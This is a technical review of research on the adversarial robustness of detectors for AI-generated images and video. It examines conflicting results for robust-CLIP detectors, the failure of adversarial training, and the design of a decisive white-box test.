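Seven months after the first white-box test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked UnivFD-R2 and UnivFD-R4 again in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*. They wanted to compare the two detectors with their own defence, TRIM, which corrects a detector's output without retraining it. At a budget of 8/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of the two robust detectors to about 3% on one dataset and about 11% on another. Mavali and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.865 for UnivFD-R2 under an attack also called PGD, with the same budget.

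### The 2025 retest

Zhang and colleagues used two balanced datasets of the same size. One has 360,000 photographs and 360,000 ProGAN images. The other is a sample from GenImage, with real images from ImageNet and fakes from eight generators. These are the accuracies in percent, next to those of the ordinary UnivFD from the same paper.

| Dataset | Detector | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner |
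|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | UnivFD | 98.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| ProGAN | UnivFD-R2 | 80.96 | 3.36 | 1.92 | 76.63 |
| ProGAN | UnivFD-R4 | 80.96 | 3.36 | 2.11 | 76.73 |
| GenImage | UnivFD | 91.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| GenImage | UnivFD-R2 | 79.80 | 11.21 | 8.21 | 74.97 |
| GenImage | UnivFD-R4 | 79.80 | 11.04 | 8.11 | 75.68 |

A detector that called every image fake would score 50% in every column, far above 3% or 11%. Zhang and colleagues also report an average of 40.72% for UnivFD-R2 on ProGAN, but that includes the accuracy on unattacked images. The average over the attacks alone is 27.3%, and nearly all of that comes from the Carlini-Wagner column.

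The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) works differently from PGD. It has no fixed budget and looks for a small perturbation δ that changes the verdict, by solving

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the perturbation and m is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. The constant κ is the margin by which the wrong class should win, here 10, and c sets how much a wrong verdict counts relative to a small change. If c is large enough and the attack runs for long enough, it should fool any detector, because nothing stops it from turning the image into a different one. If c is too small, the penalty on ‖δ‖² wins and the attack leaves the image almost as it was.

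This probably happened here. The attack lowered the robust detectors' accuracy by only four or five percentage points, even though PGD easily found images that fooled them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the robust encoder protects only against C&W, but they do not report c or the number of iterations, and 77% accuracy under an attack with no limit on perturbation size mostly reflects where the optimiser stopped. Still, C&W flipped almost every classification by the ordinary UnivFD, presumably with the same settings, so the robust encoder does seem to require a larger perturbation.

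### The metric does not explain the gap

If an attack shifts every score upwards by the same amount, accuracy at the old threshold can fall to 50% while the AUROC stays the same. For UnivFD-R2's retest, however, the possibility that it still ranked the images well and only had a badly placed threshold can be ruled out by a short argument.

Let a be the share of attacked real images that the detector classifies correctly, and b the same share for attacked fakes. With equal numbers of both, the accuracy is A = (a + b)/2. Now draw one real image and one fake at random. The AUROC is the chance that the fake has the higher score. If the detector gets both images wrong, the fake lies below the threshold and the real image above it, so the fake has the lower score. The fake can only have the higher score when the detector gets at least one of the two right, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − a)(1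 − b). Therefore

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab ≤ a + b = 2A

An accuracy of 3.36% thus limits the AUROC to about 0.067. On GenImage, the limit for UnivFD-R2 is 0.224 under PGD and 0.164 under AutoAttack. Conversely, an AUROC of 0.865 would require an accuracy of at least 43% at every threshold.

The argument assumes that the attacker changed both real and fake images and that the reported accuracy covers both. Zhang and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but they plot the features of attacked real images and attacked fakes separately. They also report accuracies close to 50% under attack for several detectors that give nearly every image the same score. Such a detector would be about 50% accurate on a balanced mix of real and fake images, but close to 0% or 100% accurate on fakes alone.

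The 2026 version of the paper by Mavali and colleagues also includes accuracies, which allow a comparison without the bound. Under PGD, UnivFD-R2 classified 66.0% of images correctly and UnivFD-R4 classified 69.9% correctly.

### What else could differ

The high accuracy figures are more likely to be misleading than the low ones, because a weak attack can make a detector look robust. The low figures come from actual images that fooled the detector, so they are misleading only if the experimenters exceeded the perturbation budget, tested a faulty detector or made a reporting error.

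These are the settings that might matter, as far as each group describes them.

| Setting | Mavali and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | white-box | white-box |
| PGD steps | 40 steps of ε/30 | not given |
| Linear layer on the robust encoder | retrained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | not given |
| Test images | Synthbuster | ProGAN and GenImage |
| Image size and point of resizing | not given | not given |

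The small steps in the 2024 attack look suspicious at first because PGD did less damage to UnivFD-R2 than one-step FGSM. Mavali and colleagues also ran the basic iterative method with ten steps of ε/5, and its AUROC of 0.801 fell between the other two. The attacks did less damage as the steps got smaller, the opposite of what would be expected from attacks that follow the detector's own gradients.

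But small steps can hardly explain the whole gap. Suppose 30 of the 40 steps moved a typical pixel value one way and 10 moved it back. The net movement would be 20 steps of ε/30, or about 5.3/255. That is still more than the budget used to train either encoder, and it should have lowered the AUROC by much more than 0.053.

The loss function is an even less likely explanation. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, has almost no gradient when the detector is extremely confident in a correct answer, which can stall an attack. However, the 2024 attack reduced the ordinary UnivFD's AUROC to 0, and there is no obvious reason why the robust detectors would have been more confident.

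A better explanation is that the perturbations came from the gradients of the ordinary UnivFD, not those of the robust detectors, although Mavali and colleagues describe the test as white-box. This would explain the odd ordering of the attacks. In their later experiments, Mavali and colleagues found that PGD images transfer poorly, which they attribute to PGD's reliance on the source model's specific gradients. FGSM takes a single coarse step that depends less on those details, so it could well do more damage than PGD after a transfer.

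The size of the effect also fits transferred attacks. PGD images made on two convolutional detectors lowered the ordinary UnivFD's AUROC only from 0.914 to 0.805 and 0.775. The 2024 results for the robust detectors look like failed transfers of this kind. If the 2026 attacks on the robust detectors were also transferred, as their results suggest, those results do not conflict with the retest, because they measure something different.

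Zhang and colleagues do not say which model they used to compute gradients either, but it was almost certainly the robust detector itself. Their attack reduced accuracy to 3%, and perturbations made for ordinary CLIP have little effect on RobustCLIP.

CLIP's ViT-L/14 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so most test images have to be shrunk first. An attacker can perturb the image before or after this resizing. The choice makes little difference if the attack computes gradients through the resizing step, because each new pixel is roughly a weighted average of old ones and shifts by ε when they all shift by ε. If someone resizes the image after the attack, part of the perturbation is lost.

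Neither group reports where the resizing took place. In the 2024 setup, however, perturbations of a quarter of one brightness step made the ordinary UnivFD fail, so the setup can't have been destroying most of the perturbation. The convergence check in the 2026 version does not help here because it covered only images transferred between ordinary detectors, where extra PGD steps add little anyway. In that check, 5, 10 and 20 steps gave average AUROCs within 0.002 of one another.

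The choice of training data probably explains part of the disagreement about unattacked images. The retest found a loss of 17.8 percentage points on ProGAN and 12.0 on GenImage. Mavali and colleagues found a gain of 1.8 points for UnivFD-R2 and a loss of 3.2 for UnivFD-R4. In the retest, the ordinary UnivFD was trained on images from the same collection as the test images and came close to 99% on ProGAN. It could rely on faint traces of a familiar generator, which a robust encoder is likely to suppress. Two of the three sources in the 2026 tests, Chameleon and GPT-4o, contain fakes from outside the training data, so the ordinary detector had less of this advantage to lose.

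The data seem less likely to explain the different results under attack. In both studies, the robust detectors were roughly 80% accurate on unattacked images. The data could account for the gap only if the images in one study lay several times further from the decision boundary than those in the other, and nothing in either paper suggests this.

A more serious uncertainty is that Zhang and colleagues do not say how they trained the classifier on top of the encoder. FARE keeps the new embeddings close to CLIP's, so they could have put the old linear layer on the new encoder without retraining it. If they did, their detectors would have been less accurate and easier to attack than detectors with a retrained layer.

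The retest contains one clear anomaly, which may reflect an error in the experiments. UnivFD-R2 and UnivFD-R4 use different encoders, but they have the same clean accuracy to the hundredth of a percentage point on both datasets, and the same accuracy under PGD on ProGAN. In every other comparison, the encoder trained at 4/255 does worse on unattacked images.

The simplest explanation is that Zhang and colleagues loaded the same encoder twice. Accuracy on unattacked images would then be identical, while attacks with random starting points would give slightly different results each time. The table shows almost exactly this pattern, though a copying error is also possible. The encoder can't have been ordinary CLIP, because C&W would then have brought the accuracy close to zero. So at least one robust encoder failed under PGD, but the retest doesn't show whether a larger training budget helps.

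AutoAttack's results may also be unreliable. It includes a form of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD alone. But a UnivFD that Zhang and colleagues had adversarially trained on GenImage scored 0.68% accuracy under PGD and 23.05% under AutoAttack. This may be because one of AutoAttack's standard losses needs at least three classes, and a detector has only two. Such a fault makes a detector look more robust than it is, so it can't explain the low figures for the robust encoder.

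A common mistake is to apply the attack budget after normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values before they enter CLIP. CLIP's normalisation divides pixel values by about 0.27, so a nominal budget of 8/255 would shrink to about 2/255 in the image itself. The 2026 attacks seem free of this error. Mavali and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 34 decibels for their PGD images, which corresponds to a typical change of about 5/255. It is unclear whether the 2024 attacks had this problem.

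UnivFD with a robust encoder probably does fail under a white-box attack at 8/255, as the retest found, and the 2024 figures probably come from an attack that was weak or aimed at the wrong model. The retest's finding also fits better than the 2024 figures do with the steep fall in the encoders' classification accuracy that Schlarmann and colleagues measured at only 4/255. The retest's exact numbers are less trustworthy because of the duplicated results. They also don't show how the detectors would perform at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets the encoders were trained for.

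Zhang and colleagues speculate that the defence fails because an encoder fine-tuned on general tasks does not learn to tell clean images from attacked ones. But a detector can be robust without making that distinction, as long as it gives an image the same label before and after the attack. A simpler explanation is that real and generated images often differ only in faint details, so they lie close to the decision boundary.

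### A third test, with a larger encoder

Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, applied FARE's loss to a different detector and reported strong results. Their paper is mainly about a system that looks up an image's origin in an encrypted registry, with the detector as a fallback for images the registry does not contain. The detector combines a DFN ViT-H encoder, a larger relative of CLIP trained on more carefully filtered data, with a linear support vector machine, which serves the same purpose as UnivFD's linear layer.

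For the undefended version, they fine-tuned the encoder on 10,000 pairs of photographs and Stable Diffusion XL images. This lowered its average accuracy from 76.7% to 71.1%, another case in which a frozen encoder generalised better. They then trained the robust version on ImageNet for 20,000 iterations, with a budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps per image.

The test used 1,000 Synthbuster images from each of four commercial generators, with the same 1,000 photographs for comparison each time. The attack was 100-step APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. These are the accuracies in percent.

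| Generator | Undefended, no attack | Robust, no attack | Undefended, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Undefended, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 55.9 | 54.0 | 64.5 | 83.8 | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| DALL-E 3 | 97.2 | 84.7 | 66.0 | 86.7 | 68.5 | 86.4 |
| Firefly | 62.3 | 57.4 | 63.2 | 82.6 | 64.1 | 82.5 |
| Midjourney v5 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 65.1 | 85.0 | 66.2 | 83.8 |
| Average | 71.1 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 66.3 | 83.7 |

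Singhi and colleagues conclude that the robust model loses little on clean data and does much better under attack. But in the table, the robust detector's accuracy is 20 points higher under attack than on clean images, which can't happen if the attack works. The budget always allows an attacker to leave an image unaltered, so the attacker can leave alone every image that the detector already gets wrong. Accuracy under attack can therefore be at most the clean accuracy of 64.4%.

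The undefended detector's results are just as implausible. It lost only six points at 4/255, while attacks on ordinary CLIP detectors elsewhere succeed almost every time at a fraction of that budget. It also did slightly better at 8/255 than at 4/255.

One possible cause is that the perturbation pushed every image towards "fake". The detector would then catch nearly all the fakes from every generator, and most of its errors would be on the photographs, which all four comparisons share. Accuracy would therefore be similar for all four generators, as it is in the attacked columns, whereas accuracy in the unattacked columns varies widely. This is a guess, and the paper does not give the separate figures for real and fake images that would confirm it.

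The same paper's results for DinoHash, an image-fingerprinting model that Singhi and colleagues also made robust, have a similar problem. DinoHash scored higher under APGD at 8/255 (64.8%) than at 4/255 (62.0%), even though a larger budget can only help the attacker. Yet when they tried an existing defence called DISCO, they found that standard PGD broke it easily and concluded that its reported robustness was heavily overstated.

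The results on unattacked images do not depend on the attack, so they may well be sound. The robust version lost about 32% of the undefended detector's advantage over guessing, which would achieve 50% accuracy. In the retest, the corresponding losses were 37% on ProGAN and 29% on GenImage.

Singhi and colleagues first trained DinoHash's model to give an attacked image the same fingerprint as the unattacked one, using the model being trained to produce both fingerprints. It soon gave every image the same fingerprint, which satisfies that goal perfectly. They fixed this by comparing the model's output with that of a frozen copy of the original model, as FARE does.

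No other group appears to have published a replication with UnivFD-R2 or UnivFD-R4. *Adversarial Mixture of Experts Post-Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the retest, describes a new defence that keeps the encoder fixed and trains new classifiers on attacked images. Its reference list includes Mavali and colleagues' paper but not *Robust CLIP*, so it probably does not repeat the test.

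### What a decisive test would need

A convincing test could start from the code that Mavali and colleagues have published. It would first confirm that the two robust detectors contain different encoders, each with its own retrained linear layer. The attack should then target the score s(x) directly, lowering it for fakes and raising it for real images, which avoids any problems with the loss. It should compute gradients through the robust detector itself, including the resizing and normalisation steps, and enforce the budget on the original pixel values. APGD with a hundred or more steps and several random starts would be a reasonable choice.

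Accuracy should be measured at budgets from 1/255 to at least 16/255, because the curve helps check whether the attack works properly. Accuracy should fall as the budget and the number of steps increase, and it should reach zero when the budget is large enough. No single-step attack should do more damage than the multi-step one. The 2024 test fails the single-step check, and the test by Singhi and colleagues fails the budget check.

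It would also help to test the same images with perturbations made on the ordinary UnivFD. If these left the AUROC near 0.86 while the direct attack brought it close to zero, the source of the gradients would probably explain the conflict. These tests need little computing because 250 real images and 250 fakes are enough. At that size, the sampling error of the AUROC is at most about 0.03, and the two published results are about 0.8 apart.

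## Adversarially training the detector itself

RobustCLIP learned stable embeddings without using real/fake labels. Adversarial training, which Carlini and Farid had suggested, uses these labels to train the detector itself. It is the standard defence for ordinary image classifiers, but it often leaves detectors of generated images no more accurate than guessing, even on unattacked images. A video detector that started from a robust encoder has since avoided this problem, so the initial encoder may matter more than the training method.

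### The min-max objective and TRADES

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training tries to make it small on the worst image that an attacker could produce from each of them:

minimise over θ: average of max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In each training step, PGD first perturbs the images in the batch to raise the current detector's loss. A gradient step then adjusts the detector's weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images, using their true labels. Papers usually call this version of adversarial training PGD-AT.

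TRADES, a method from 2019, treats accuracy and stability as separate aims:

minimise over θ: average of L(f(x), y) + η · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)), over the same δ

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unattacked image. The second, weighted by η, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the detector's probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the original and is zero when they are the same. With η = 0 this is ordinary training, and a large η favours stable outputs over clean accuracy.

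In *CivicBench*, a benchmark for detecting AI-generated political video, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) worked out how strongly the second term acts on a detector with a single score. Let z be the score of a fake before the attack, z′ its score afterwards and σ the sigmoid function. The gradient moves z′ towards z with strength η|σ(z) − σ(z′)|, which depends only on the gap between the two probabilities. A detector that rates a fake at 50.1% before an attack and 49.9% after it therefore incurs almost no penalty, although the attack has changed the verdict.

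### Training runs that fail to converge

In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to show that their new attack worked against many detectors, including defended ones. They tried adversarially training UnivFD and CNNSpot, the ResNet-50 design that Carlini and Farid had attacked, with PGD-AT and TRADES. Neither method converged, and clean accuracy often fell to around 50%.

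Zhang and colleagues studied the problem more closely in their paper on TRIM and also tried randomized adversarial training (RAT), which adds random noise to the weights during training so that small changes to them have little effect on the trained detector. The accuracies below are in percent for the same two detectors, with PGD at 8/255.

| Detector | Training | ProGAN, no attack | ProGAN, PGD | GenImage, no attack | GenImage, PGD |
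|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | ordinary | 99.89 | 0.00 | 95.49 | 0.00 |
| CNNSpot | PGD-AT | 50.63 | 49.90 | 50.67 | 49.72 |
| CNNSpot | TRADES | 50.12 | 6.54 | 55.22 | 9.41 |
| CNNSpot | RAT | 50.17 | 0.90 | 50.02 | 0.74 |
| UnivFD | ordinary | 98.76 | 0.00 | 91.79 | 0.00 |
| UnivFD | PGD-AT | 69.61 | 0.00 | 49.73 | 0.68 |
| UnivFD | TRADES | 95.49 | 0.00 | 56.81 | 0.04 |
| UnivFD | RAT | 98.32 | 0.20 | 51.78 | 15.94 |

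The eight results that Diao and colleagues report match this table after rounding, and the two papers share three authors. The results almost certainly come from the same experiments, so the second paper doesn't replicate the first.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two detectors that look for low-level traces, FreqNet (high-frequency patterns) and NPR (relations between neighbouring pixels). NPR trained with PGD-AT on GenImage had the best accuracy under PGD of all 24 training runs, 52.48%, but its clean accuracy fell from 95.44% to 61.73%.

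The table shows two kinds of failure. CNNSpot with PGD-AT assigns nearly every image to the same class. It scores about 50% with or without an attack because the attacker can't change an output that barely depends on the image, so its 49.90% under PGD is not useful robustness. UnivFD with TRADES on ProGAN still reaches 95.49% on clean images, but an attack reverses every classification, as it does for the undefended detector.

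Reducing the training budget below 8/255 did not restore CNNSpot's clean accuracy on ProGAN. Zhang and colleagues repeated PGD-AT with budgets of 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255, and clean accuracy stayed between 50.7% and 50.9%. They found that TRADES did no better at 4/255 or 2/255. They don't report the same test for UnivFD.

### How giving up can lower the loss

The training loss of PGD-AT fluctuated around 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a detector that gives every image a 50% probability of being synthetic. Neither paper explains why PGD-AT ends at this loss while the other method can preserve clean accuracy, but the difference between their loss functions may be the reason.

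Take the earlier example of a fake with a score of 3, which an attack can lower by 5.9 to −2.9. The loss on the attacked image is ln(1 + e^2.9), or about 2.95. Now multiply the last layer's weights and offset by a factor c. The score and the attacker's effect on it both scale with c, so the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(2.9c))

This loss falls as c shrinks, reaching its minimum of ln 2 at c = 0. The same holds for a whole training set if attacks can shift the scores by more, on average, than the margin by which images are classified correctly. As long as the features stay fragile, the detector therefore minimizes its PGD-AT loss by ignoring them.

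TRADES has a different optimum. With η = 1, the same fake has a clean loss of 0.05 and a KL penalty of about 2.62. At c = 0.01, its score is 0.03, or −0.029 after the attack. The clean loss rises to 0.678, but the penalty drops to about 0.0004, so the total falls from about 2.67 to about 0.678, slightly below ln 2. Near zero, the benefit of a nonzero score grows in proportion to c and the penalty only in proportion to c², so some nonzero score always gives a lower total loss than a score of zero. The detector can then classify unattacked images correctly, with hardly any confidence, while an attack still flips every classification. UnivFD's results on ProGAN, 95.49% on clean images and 0% under attack, appear to fit this pattern.

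The other TRADES results fit less well, since clean accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%. But when all scores are close to zero, a small error in the offset b puts both classes on the same side of the threshold. Clean accuracy then drops to about 50%, and an attack can still push it far lower, as happened here. AUROC would show whether these detectors still ranked images correctly, but Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy.

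### Whether UnivFD's encoder was frozen

The scaling argument assumes that the features feeding the last layer do not change. They can't change in standard UnivFD, because the encoder is frozen. Neither paper says whether the encoder stayed frozen during adversarial training.

How to interpret the UnivFD results depends on whether the encoder was frozen. Training only the linear layer can change the direction w it uses in the embedding space, but it can't make the embedding itself more stable. If the encoder was frozen, the failure shows that adversarial training found no robust direction in ordinary CLIP's embeddings, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the encoder were trained too. The high clean accuracy with TRADES and RAT on ProGAN is consistent with a frozen encoder but doesn't settle the question, because a fully trained encoder could also do well on images from a familiar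 generator. If Zhang and colleagues trained the whole CNNSpot network, as its standard recipe does, a frozen encoder can't explain its collapse.

Measurements by Cakiroglu and colleagues show that a linear layer on ordinary CLIP has little room to resist attacks. They embed each video frame, average the embeddings and apply a linear layer. For each clip they compare the margin, its distance from the detection threshold along w, with the reach, the furthest an attack can move the embedding along w towards the threshold. A clip keeps its label when the margin exceeds the reach. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound from earlier is looser because it counts the embedding's full shift, which was six to seven times as large as the shift along w.

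The table gives medians over the generated clips that each detector flags in AIGVDBench, a general video benchmark. The last column gives the perturbation budget, in steps of 1/255, at which the detector would stop flagging the typical clip.

| Encoder under the linear layer | Margin | Reach at 1/255 | Break budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.019 | 0.2962 | 0.06 |
| RobustCLIP, trained at 2/255 | 0.016 | 0.0093 | 1.7 |
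| RobustCLIP, trained at 4/255 | 0.021 | 0.0062 | 3.9 |
| Δ-CLIP | 0.022 | 0.0022 | 10.7 |

Δ-CLIP is a larger encoder trained on attacked images throughout pretraining, rather than made robust afterwards. The margins are nearly the same for all four encoders, but the reach varies by a factor of more than 100. With ordinary CLIP, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store has about 16 times the reach needed. A less exposed direction w may exist, but its exposure would have to be more than ten times lower.

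The two middle rows are also relevant to the conflicting results for UnivFD-R2 and UnivFD-R4, because they use the same encoders with a linear layer on top. A typical fake clip is misclassified at a perturbation of 1.7/255 or 3.9/255, so an attack at 8/255 should defeat most of them. This agrees with the low accuracy in the retest by Zhang and colleagues, but not with the AUROC of about 0.86 from 2024. However, video is a different task, and averaging several frames may change both quantities.

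### The explanation by mutual information

Diao and colleagues blame what they call an intrinsic data imbalance. Their training sets contain equal numbers of real and fake images, so they presumably mean that fakes are more uniform than photographs. In their explanation, a detector learns a few low-level artifacts early, and adversarial training destroys these brittle features, leaving it nothing to learn from. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

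Zhang and colleagues offer a more formal account. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Y be the label, Z the features of the unattacked image, ΔZ the change that the attack makes to them and Z̃ = Z + ΔZ the attacked features. The account rests on the relation

I(Z̃; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

The left side is the information about the label in the attacked features, which they assume adversarial training maximises. The right side contains the information about the label in the clean features and any further information the attack's shift adds once the clean features are known. They argue that adversarial training sacrifices the clean information, after which the features of real and fake images overlap and the detector collapses.

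The sum on the right does have an exact meaning. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(Z, ΔZ; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

so it is the information available to someone who sees Z and ΔZ separately. A detector sees only their sum, and adding two numbers usually loses information about them. In general, therefore,

I(Z̃; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

The two sides are close only if H(Y | Z̃), the uncertainty about the label given the sum, is close to H(Y | Z, ΔZ), the uncertainty given both parts. Zhang and colleagues assume this in their proof, arguing that the sum contains all the information in both parts.

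The assumption can fail badly in the case a defender worries about, when an attack makes real and fake images look alike. Suppose that real images have the feature −1 and fakes have +1, and that the attack moves both to 0. The clean feature identifies the label perfectly, so the right side is ln 2, the maximum for two equally common classes. The attacked feature is the same for every image and carries no information about the label, so the left side is 0.

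Because mutual information is never negative, near-equality in the relation would also mean, oddly, that attacked features carry at least about as much information about the label as clean ones. The relation does not contain the trade-off that the account needs either, because both terms on the right have a plus sign.

The experiment can't test the relation either. Zhang and colleagues estimate I(Z; Y) as the entropy of the labels minus the loss on clean images, and I(Z̃; Y) as the same entropy minus the loss on attacked images. They then get the third quantity by subtraction:

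estimated I(ΔZ; Y | Z) = clean loss − attacked loss

The two sides therefore agree by construction. The estimate is also negative whenever an attack raises the loss, but true mutual information can't be negative. If an attack swaps +1 and −1 in every feature, the attacked features still determine the label completely, although a classifier using its old rule gets everything wrong. The loss measures how well the current classifier performs, and only indirectly how much information its features contain.

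During adversarial training for detection, the clean loss stays near ln 2, so the classifier never starts to learn.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure on the same network, a ResNet-50, with photographs of dogs and cats, and the training did not collapse. This task also has two classes, so a basic programming error or a general problem with two-class training is unlikely to explain the detector's collapse. Something about telling real from generated images must make the difference.

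They also attacked ordinarily trained ResNet-50s at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and found that the features moved further in the detectors than in the dog-and-cat classifier, even at small budgets. This fits the idea that the allowed perturbation is larger than the detectors' margin, but the distance alone doesn't settle it, because it also matters how far apart the two classes are in each network. Dogs and cats differ in shape, so a change of 8/255 can't turn one into the other, but the traces a generator leaves can be fainter than that change.

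### Detectors that measure reconstruction error

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide a partial comparison in *Fragile Reconstruction*, where they adversarially trained two detectors from another family, which rely on how well a diffusion model can reproduce an image.

DIRE runs the image backwards through a diffusion model until it becomes noise, regenerates it, and takes the absolute difference from the original at every pixel. These differences tend to be smaller for images from diffusion models than for photographs, and a classifier learns to tell the two kinds of difference map apart. LaRE², which is faster, compresses the image into the diffusion model's smaller internal representation, adds noise once, and measures the error in the model's estimate of that noise.

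Without any defence, a 100-step APGD attack at 8/255 brought both detectors' accuracy close to zero. Jiang and colleagues measured the following accuracies, in percent, after adversarially training the detectors. Each set of images contained equal numbers of ImageNet photographs and images from a single generator.

| Generator | DIRE, no attack | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², no attack | LaRE², attacked |
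|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 23.1 |
| FLUX | 85.6 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 90.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 27.9 |
| VQDM | 76.4 | 3.4 | 75.5 | 38.5 |

After adversarial training, DIRE lost much of its nearly perfect clean accuracy and gained essentially no robustness. LaRE² did better, but its accuracy under attack is still below 50% on three of the four generators, and only its FLUX result is impressive.

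Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by a signal-to-noise ratio. With φ(x) now standing for the reconstruction error of image x, they compute

ρ(x) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

which is the change caused by the attack relative to the size of the original error. For DIRE it averaged about 0.9, so the attack's effect was nearly as large as the whole signal. For LaRE² it was lower, and FLUX, where training worked best, was also a case in which attacks changed the features relatively little. If the perturbation drowns the signal, the classifier has nothing to learn from.

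This is close to the comparison of margin and reach, and it is probably partly right. But ρ divides by the size of the entire feature, while a detector depends only on the part that differs between real and fake images. If that part is an even smaller fraction of the feature, a small ρ could still be enough to defeat the detector.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the two detectors differently. Calculating gradients through a diffusion model at every step required too much compute, so they took a shortcut for each. For DIRE, they perturbed the finished difference maps, with budgets meant to correspond to those in pixels. The final test perturbed the pixels, which can change the map in ways that were absent from training. For LaRE², they perturbed the pixels during training and ignored only the gradient through the error calculation.

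LaRE²'s classifier receives the image as well as the error map. Adversarial training may have taught it to rely on more robust features of the image, in which case its success would be weak evidence that reconstruction errors are robust. DIRE's failure may thus come from the signal, the training shortcut or both. A fairer test would perturb the pixels first and then compute DIRE's difference maps from the attacked images. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) proposes that order as a defence, training a classifier on the reconstruction differences of both original and attacked images.

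### Blur and compression as a substitute

After adversarial training failed, Diao and colleagues tried blurring some training images and compressing some as JPEGs, which takes less computation. Developers often do this so that detectors can handle pictures from the internet. It might also help against attacks if it teaches the detector to ignore fine pixel noise.

They trained a Swin Transformer, which is not CLIP-based, on ProGAN images and raised the probability of blurring and compression from 10% to 50%. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

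| Attack | 10% augmentation | 50% augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 98.8 | 86.6 |
| PGD | 99.3 | 87.3 |
| S²I, a frequency-based attack | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| FPBA, their own attack | 100.0 | 99.2 |

Most of the modest benefit suggested by the first three rows disappears in the last row, under FPBA. This attack randomly alters the image's frequency spectrum at each step and averages gradients over several small networks attached to the model. It still succeeded almost every time, so most of the images that survived PGD did so only because PGD failed to find a perturbation that worked. FPBA also outperformed PGD against an ordinary CNNSpot, fooling it on 98.9% of ProGAN test images compared with 78.3% for PGD. Diao and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become too small to guide an attack although the model is still easy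 to fool.

JPEG compression at test time also made almost no difference to white-box attacks, in which the perturbations were generated using the same ResNet-50 being attacked. It did weaken attacks transferred to other detectors, more so as JPEG quality decreased. The augmentation test needs to be repeated on a CLIP-based detector, but there is no obvious reason to expect a better result, since training on blurred images doesn't change a frozen encoder.

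### Training recipes that avoid the collapse

Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy much. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) kept clean performance almost unchanged in detectors of manipulated faces, although they tested the trained detectors with attacks made on the undefended versions.

Some recent work has adversarially trained CLIP-based detectors to recognise images from unfamiliar generators rather than to resist attacks. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) uses low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices that modify the encoder while its original weights stay fixed. The training set was Stable Diffusion 1.4 images plus 6,000 "on-manifold" adversarial examples, which stay close to what a generator would normally produce. Average accuracy on GenImage rose by 15.4 percentage points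 to 94.6% with the smallest adapters, and by about 12 points with larger ones.

*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) instead introduces the attack gradually when training a video detector. It uses no perturbations for the first two epochs, then increases their strength linearly. The perturbations apply only to a selected 10% of the encoder's internal representations of image patches. The encoder's learning rate is one hundredth that of the new layers.

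Both recipes let CLIP's encoder adapt without ruining the detector, so some forms of adversarial training are compatible with good clean accuracy. But their perturbations differ from a PGD attacker's, and better accuracy on new generators is not evidence of robustness to pixel changes. It is still unknown whether gradual budgets or low-rank adapters would prevent the collapse under PGD-AT.

Cakiroglu and colleagues come closest to an answer. Their detector, Tau-Anchor, starts from Δ-CLIP and classifies a video by averaging the embeddings of 11 frames. They first train only the linear layer, then unfreeze the last four of the encoder's 32 blocks and continue training on attacked real and generated clips, using a single attack step from a random starting point within 4/255. The loss also penalizes moving embeddings away from those of the original encoder, much like FARE's frozen reference,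 and includes a term that pushes attacked fakes beyond the detector's operating threshold.

They also replaced this loss with three standard ones, keeping the same encoder, attack and unfrozen blocks. The three were PGD-AT's objective, TRADES, and MART, a variant that gives extra weight to images the detector already gets wrong. They trained all versions on AIGVDBench and tested them on CivicBench, which contains real political footage and videos of invented politicians made with eight generators. The threshold allows 5% false alarms on unattacked real clips. The table's middle columns give the share of fakes each detector catches, and the last column gives the share of real clips it flags after an attack.

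| Training | AUROC, no attack | Fakes caught, no attack | Fakes caught, 2/255 | Fakes caught, 4/255 | Real clips flagged, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer only, no attacks | 0.638 | 18.2% | 13.4% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| PGD-AT's objective | 0.935 | 74.7% | 69.1% | 55.1% | 23.9% |
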